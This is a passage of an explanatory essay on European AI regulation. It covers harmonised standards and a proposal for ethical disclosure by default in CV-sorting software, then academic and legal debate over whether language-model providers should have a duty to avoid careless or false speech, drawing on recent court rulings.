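| Answer the question | A threshold, such as a maximum gap between groups | The standards committee |
| Track consensus | Values already agreed in laws and treaties | The provider, wherever the consensus runs out |
| Ethical disclosure by default | Minimum tests, documents and public reporting | Organisations using the system, people affected by it, courts and regulators |

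They reject the first pathway because standards bodies have little democratic legitimacy. Industry has great influence over them, and the discussions are so technical that they tend to exclude everyone else. The right threshold also depends on the job, the applicants and the employer, so a general standard cannot set it. Even a body with wider membership may not reach agreement. The Commission's 52-member expert group on AI worked for nine months and could not agree on any uses of AI to rule out.

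Standards bodies have usually taken the second pathway, which Laux and colleagues illustrate with the history of ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's consumer policy committee, which mainly reflected industry's interests, recommended a standard that companies could be certified against. A more diverse advisory group, with members from labour, environmental and consumer groups and from developing countries, wanted guidance only. The group told ISO that ISO "does not have the authority or legitimacy to set social obligations", and ISO largely followed its advice.

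Deferring to existing law proved difficult too. The drafters wanted to include the precautionary principle, which concerns acting against possible harm before the science is certain, but states disagreed about whether such action had to be cost-effective. Some governments feared that the text might help create customary international law. Delegates who were formally independent experts began to defend their governments' positions, and the final text mostly kept to principles already well accepted.

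ISO is similarly cautious in its documents on AI. Its 2021 report on bias describes ways of measuring unfairness but does not define fairness, because of its "highly socially and ethically contextual nature". Organisations can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, but each must set its own requirements for data quality.

Laux and colleagues worry that European standards of this kind would give a false sense of safety. A provider could choose its own threshold for fairness and still benefit from the presumption of conformity. If the system then treated people unfairly, the blame might fall on an employee who used it but had no influence over its design.

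### What disclosure would require of CV-sorting software

Under ethical disclosure by default, the standard would not set the threshold for acceptable risk, but the provider could no longer set it alone. The provider would have to run a minimum set of tests and give the results to the people who decide. Laux and colleagues list the kinds of tests and documents this would involve.

Suppose a city council wants to buy software that ranks CVs. The provider tests it on 500 men and 500 women at two cut-off scores.

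| Cut-off | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate as a share of men's | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 (20%) | 75 (15%) | 75% | 175 |
| Looser | 150 (30%) | 135 (27%) | 90% | 285 |

Today the provider could deliver the software with the strict cut-off and write in its own assessment that the remaining bias was acceptable. With disclosure by default, the council would see both rows and would have to decide whether the smaller gap was worth 110 more interviews. It would also receive:

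- results on several measures of fairness, with any method the provider used to reduce bias;
- a datasheet saying whose CVs the provider trained the system on, and who labelled them as good or bad;
- an explanation of individual rankings, which could be a counterfactual such as "two more years of experience would have put you on the shortlist";
- an impact assessment covering equality and privacy;
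- a record of the ethical choices the provider made, such as why it preferred this model to a less accurate but more even one.

Rejected applicants, a civil society group acting for them, a judge or a regulator could request the same material. Laux and colleagues say each standard should specify who is eligible. They compare the arrangement to how hospitals, universities and courts already handle ethical dilemmas.

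The proposal works best for a buyer like the council, which voters can remove. A supermarket chain that buys the same software has its own commercial interests, and it's not obvious that it has more right than the provider to decide what is fair to applicants. Somebody still has to choose the minimum set of tests, and the fairness measures that led to levelling down show that this choice is not neutral. People are unlikely to debate a harm that nobody measured. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, so a provider that disliked disclosure could try to prove its compliance in another way, unless lawmakers wrote a duty to disclose into the Act.

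The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that organisations using AI often have fewer resources than developers and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. If a provider gave a council 200 pages of test results, the council might be no better able to judge the software but much easier to blame. Disclosure would therefore have to add to the provider's duties without changing its liability.

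### The case for standards, and the cost of waiting

The same committee supports the general approach of the EU law and called for a British AI bill that would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk, with strong sanctions. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) defends standards on technical grounds, arguing that they turn abstract values into requirements and tests that an auditor can reproduce. Without standards, each provider must work out what the EU Act means, so even a standard that avoids the hardest questions may reduce a provider's freedom somewhat.

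*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* is also more favourable to the Act. Most people cannot check an AI system, so they need something to stand in for their own judgement, and the CE mark (the label that shows a product meets EU rules) can do this as long as regulators supervise the process behind it. Laux and colleagues agree that people need intermediaries but doubt whether these will be independent enough.

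Wider participation takes time, and delay harms the people the Act is supposed to protect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July.

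| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material; a duty to mark AI-generated content, for certain systems already on sale before August |
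| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as CV sorting and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The duties for CV-sorting software were due to start in August 2026, but applicants will now wait another 16 months for them. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) makes the opposite objection to Mittelstadt's. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only bought the EU time. She would presumably see mandatory ethical disclosure as another burden.

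To publish standards faster, CEN and CENELEC said in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they would skip the final formal vote on a draft if the earlier consultation, called the enquiry, went well. They called the measure exceptional and temporary, and the enquiry stayed open to all stakeholders. But if the vote was skipped, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version of the standard, so a trade union that objected to a definition of bias could see that definition published unchanged.

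In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard for the Act, EN 18286, on quality management. The other harmonised standards were still under development in October. EN 18286 covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, so it resembles the management standards that Laux and colleagues analysed. This only weakly supports their prediction, because the part of the Act that EN 18286 serves is itself about management. The standards on data and risk management will be a better test of the prediction.

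Participation has improved a little. Slides from the Council of the EU describe a special task group on inclusiveness in the joint committee that writes the AI standards. In November 2026, the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together outside interests, elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). But on 27 November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The complainant had earlier questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the diversity of the committee's experts. Laux and colleagues had raised much the same concerns.

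### Companies that warn about their own technology

Mittelstadt and Wachter argue that the public, which "funds and fuels" AI, should demand more from AI companies than promises of economic growth, because the companies themselves warn that AI poses existential risks. The University of Oxford published their piece, "Expert Comment: AI's existential crisis", on 20 October 2026.

The Act covers the most capable models in its chapter on general-purpose AI. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models and instead pointed companies to a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter set out their own criteria for when a systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from such models) is acceptable. The Commission can question these companies, and Uuk reports that in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety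 incidents.

Someone who regards extinction as the most important risk could agree that the public should demand more, but doubt that local decisions would help. A council can see how its CV software treats applicants and change the cut-off next year. A model that could cause extinction would endanger people who had never bought it or seen its test results, and there might be no chance to correct a mistake. On this view, a government or an international body has to set the limit in advance and be able to stop a company that is about to cross it. Such a body would rely heavily on experts, an approach that Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt criticise. Their objection to letting developers judge acceptability would still apply, and seems stronger here, because a company has even less right to accept a risk on behalf of everyone alive than on behalf of a thousand job applicants.

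## Should providers of language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?

The EU AI Act's transparency duties for chatbots do not include a duty to give true answers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, looked for such a duty elsewhere in European law, found only fragments of one, and proposed a new one. (Wachter and Mittelstadt share first authorship and decided the order of their names by a coin flip.)

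### What makes speech careless

A language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next. It learns from huge amounts of writing, much of it from the internet, and tends to repeat what it has seen most often. Developers then adjust it using feedback from people who compare its answers. These people can't check claims outside their own knowledge, and there is some evidence that they find assertive answers more believable. Truth is therefore one of several aims, alongside helpfulness, harmlessness and profit. Wachter and colleagues call language models "incidental truth tellers" because their answers are often true but their design doesn't guarantee it.

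They use the term "careless speech" for answers that appear factual and authoritative but lack due care for truth. The definition has two parts. The first is about form: the model is responding to a factual prompt, and an average user would reasonably take the response as true. Asking for the best way to cook a steak counts, because the answer depends on real cooking techniques. The second part is about content. The answer must have at least one of seven defects:

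1. It contains errors or invented facts.
2. It relies mainly on one viewpoint or school of thought.
3. It is correct but leaves out vital context.
4. It gives no sign of uncertainty where there should be some.
5. It gives no sources.
6. Its references have no basis in the texts they cite, or do not exist.
7. It summarises its sources inaccurately.

In December 2023, for example, they asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson had been indicted. Johnson had never been indicted, but Bing confused his circumstances with Donald Trump's, described a scandal, and linked to a *Financial Times* story about both men's troubles.

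That error is easy to check, and the authors, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, worry more about subtle ones. They had given an example the year before in a short article, *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators*. ChatGPT had summarized the GDPR as requiring companies to get explicit consent to process personal data. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing data, but few readers would notice the mistake.

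Careless speech is broader than hallucination, the usual word for a model's inventions, because a one-sided or incomplete answer can be careless without containing anything false. It differs from disinformation, which people spread to deceive. It is closest to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", speech by someone who wants to persuade and doesn't care whether the words are true. Wachter and colleagues think this would describe a model after only its first training, but developers then push it somewhat towards truth. The researchers also stress that the companies are the ones being careless, since a model can't care about anything.

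Read literally, the definition is very wide. "Paris" is a good answer to a question about the capital of France, but it has the fifth defect because it comes without a source. The authors accept that people can justifiably disagree about whether a given answer is careless. Such disagreement is tolerable in a philosophical concept, but a company would need to know which answers break the law.

### One person's mistake and everyone's

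The immediate harm is that someone believes something false. If she then loses money or suffers an injury, existing law may help her, so Wachter and colleagues focus on a slower harm that many people share. They fear that models will repeat majority accounts of history and science until minority accounts fade, and that people will publish the models' errors online, where developers will collect them to train the next models.

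Their evidence for this second harm is mostly indirect. They cite experiments in which image generators got worse after repeated training on a mix of real images and their own output, and they expect text models to behave similarly. They also describe the Scots edition of Wikipedia, much of it written by an American teenager who didn't speak Scots and looked up English words one at a time in a dictionary. Few people read the pages closely enough to notice. ChatGPT later answered a request for Scots as if Scots were English in a funny accent. The Wikipedia case shows how errors can survive in a trusted source, but a person made those errors without a language model. More direct evidence comes from programming, where models sometimes invent the same non-existent software package repeatedly, and an attacker can upload malicious code under that name. They say it was too early for a full account,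 and none of this evidence measures whether public knowledge is getting worse.

### Why models guess

Newer models can be much more likely to answer "I don't know." OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions that each have one right answer.

| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
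|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model got slightly fewer questions right, but it made only about a third as many errors because it declined to answer half the time. These error rates do not describe everyday use, and OpenAI notes that some models get nearly every SimpleQA question right. The test also does not detect most of the seven defects, so a model could score 100% and still give a one-sided history of a war.

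*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research behind OpenAI's post, argues that models hallucinate because training and testing reward guessing. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned them can't work them out. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores better on average by guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, than by admitting it doesn't know.

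OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and the model has probability *p* of being right. Guessing then earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, more than 75% sure. Even a penalty of 0.05 points would put the newer model ahead in the table, with 20.7 points per 100 questions against 20.25.

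OpenAI points out that a model can always decline to answer, which counts against Wachter and colleagues' claim that language models inevitably produce careless speech because of their design. But the number of errors depends heavily on what developers choose to reward, which supports Wachter and colleagues' view that companies are responsible.

### Giving the model the facts

The 2023 article suggested that users could give a model the facts and ask it to summarize them. The researchers gave ChatGPT a list of facts about the GDPR, adapted from guidance by the UK's data protection regulator, and asked it for a two-paragraph summary. This time the summary correctly presented consent as one of several legal grounds.

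Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term "zero-shot translation" for tasks in which the user supplies reliable material and the model only changes its form, for example from bullet points to prose or from data to the code for a graph. "Zero-shot" means that the model had no training for that particular material. The user can then compare the output with the material they supplied.

The GDPR example demonstrates the method with a single pair of prompts, and the paper warns that false information can still appear. The method also requires a trustworthy source, and many people ask a chatbot because they don't have one. Search companies now automate part of the process by having a model summarise web pages, as Google does in the AI Overviews shown with its search results. But nobody has vetted those pages for the user, and the model can still misreport them. *German court holds Google liable for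 false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a recent study which found that AI Overviews regularly gave incorrect information and included facts that the cited sources did not support.

### Where European law requires the truth

Wachter and colleagues considered three groups that might have a legal duty to tell the truth: people who use language models, companies that build specialised products on them, and providers of general-purpose models. Users already have such duties in some jobs. For example, an advertiser who publishes a chatbot's false claim about a product is as responsible for it as if she had written it herself. A duty is also fairly easy to justify for a specialised product, such as a chatbot that assesses patients, because it does the work of someone who already has one. It is harder to justify for a chatbot that answers questions on everything.

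Human rights law contains no general duty to tell the truth. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects incorrect statements as well as correct ones, unless they infringe someone else's rights, and it mostly binds public bodies. The European Court of Human Rights has held that people have no right to be free from false content, and it declines to settle disputes about historical fact. There are only narrower duties to tell the truth.

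| Who has a duty | What it requires | Difficulty in extending it to chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Accurate and reliable information | The provider would have to count as a journalist |
| Advertisers | No misleading claims about products | It suits tools that write advertisements, but not general chatbots |
| Researchers | Honest work without fabricated results | It might cover a company's laboratory but not its products |
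| Schools | Objective and pluralistic teaching | It suits teaching assistants, and most of the rules are national |
| Archives and libraries | Accurate records | The rules are national, and a chatbot only resembles a library |

Wachter and colleagues find the duties of archives and libraries the most promising of those connected with free expression, because people may come to use chatbots as a store of common knowledge. They also note that the EU can restrict a company's freedom to do business when the public interest requires it. The EU's Court of Justice, for instance, let authorities stop a wine seller from describing its wine as "easily digestible". This suggests that legislators could create a duty to tell the truth, although it doesn't create one itself.

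The newer technology laws add little. The AI Act's labels for AI-generated content don't show whether the content is accurate. Its duties for general-purpose models include documentation but not truthful output, and it doesn't clearly treat careless speech as a systemic risk. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, protects companies that merely host other people's content and requires them to deal with some of it. Wachter and colleagues think a company whose model writes the content gets neither the protection nor the duties, unless it also runs a platform or search engine.

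In 2024 the EU was also working on two liability laws. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for some victims to sue, but they would still have had to show specific damage, and its rules on disclosing evidence covered only high-risk systems. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive passed and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, but only for harm such as death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Victims can claim compensation for non-material harm, such as suffering, only when it results from one of these. Someone whose only harm is a false belief about the GDPR therefore can't claim compensation under the directive.

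### From autocomplete to AI Overviews

Wachter and colleagues thought the most promising route came from a German case. In 2011 the chairman of a food supplement company sued Google because its search box suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed his name. Two courts ruled against him, but in 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that the suggestions infringed his personality rights, which include protection of his reputation. The judges knew that the suggestions reflected other people's searches and not facts. But they reasoned that users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name, and that Google was responsible because its own program made the connection.

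People who use language models have similar expectations, so Wachter and colleagues thought a court could extend this reasoning to the models. They saw two limits. Google had to act only after someone told it about the problem, although it then had to prevent similar infringements. The chairman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation, and most careless speech does not damage anyone's reputation.

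German courts have since applied the law to chatbots. In LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court issued an interim injunction over a post on X in which the chatbot Grok said that an association received state funding. The account's operator offered no evidence that this was true. The court held that the operator had adopted the statement by presenting it on its account, and that users would give Grok's claims particular weight because Grok described them as fact-based. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes a ruling from Hamm against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot falsely gave its two directors specialist titles. The clinic was responsible as the business using the chatbot, even if another company had built the model.

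The most detailed ruling is LG München I (2026), from a regional court in Munich. When people typed a publisher's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search answered "yes", described the supposed scam and connected the publisher with another firm. None of the linked pages made that connection. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement and held the company directly liable for it.

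In its defence, Google cited the autocomplete ruling, which had required it to act only after a complaint. The Munich judges replied that autocomplete only completes a question, whereas an overview gives an answer, which Google can check against the pages behind it. They did not decide whether Google must do so before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained. They also rejected the argument that users know they should verify AI answers, and remarked that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. This reasoning counts against the disclaimers that Wachter and colleagues had criticised. Microsoft, for instance, compared Bing to a research assistant while telling users to double-check its facts.

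These rulings are not final. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that Google planned to challenge the Munich injunction. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, which decided the autocomplete case.

A US court refused in July 2026 to dismiss a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by Google's AI, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. He has not yet won the suit. American public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This test is awkward to apply to text that no person wrote, because it depends on what the speaker knew. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation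 by AI Hallucination*, calls Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice "sensational".

In the cases about false statements of fact, somebody had a reputation or a commercial interest to defend. Nobody could bring such a case over ChatGPT's mistake about consent, because the mistake wasn't about anyone. So although the courts have held companies responsible for what their models generate, as Wachter and colleagues hoped, they have not addressed the harm that most concerns those researchers.

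### The proposed duty

Wachter and colleagues propose that providers of both general-purpose models and specialised products have a legal duty to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models more closely with a diverse and representative range of reliable sources, and report to public institutions and civil society on how they do this. On especially contentious topics, they would also have to consult local people. The University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation* adds that companies would rank truthfulness above persuasiveness, helpfulness and profit, disclose their training data, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into answers.

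The proposal does not specify a regulator, a penalty or an acceptable rate of error. In 2019 Mittelstadt criticised AI principles for lacking sanctions and proven methods, and without these details the duty would have much the same weakness.

It is also unclear who would decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues insist that no single public or private body should, and want "open, democratic processes" in which the public helps fine-tune models and set their limits. They consider an OpenAI grant programme for such experiments a step in the right direction, but don't want companies to oversee the process alone. They describe their idea of truth as procedural, meaning it concerns how people investigate, debate and justify claims. For example, on a disputed point of history, a model might set out the main positions with their sources.

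Presenting several views works when the dispute is genuine, but somebody has to judge whether it is. A model that gave equal space to every view on vaccines would be more diverse and less accurate. Mittelstadt and his co-authors object that language models turn truth into majority opinion, but a public panel could do the same with the majority of a smaller group. Mittelstadt can fairly reply that companies already make these choices in private. In the Oxford announcement, he warns that a few of them may end up deciding which topics are off limits and "ultimately what is true".

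A duty enforced by the state could threaten free expression, especially if a government disliked a model's answers about it. The Munich case offers only limited guidance because most careless speech has no injured publisher whose interests can be weighed against the company's. In that case, the court treated the overview mainly as part of Google's commercial activity and gave more weight to the publisher's interest in removing false claims, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*. The risk to free expression would be smaller if the duty covered procedure, such as showing sources and disclosing uncertainty, rather than the content of answers. Companies could then comply without adopting an official view, although a model's answers could still cite poor sources and be confidently wrong.

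The difficulty of proving harm may be easier to solve than it looks. Wachter and colleagues compare careless speech to environmental damage, which is also gradual and spread over many people. A regulator can limit a factory's emissions without identifying anyone the smoke made ill. It could similarly test models on thousands of questions with settled answers and penalise providers whose models were confidently wrong too often. OpenAI's figures show that companies can already measure this. But the test would not detect one-sided or incomplete answers, which are a large part of what Wachter and colleagues want to prevent.
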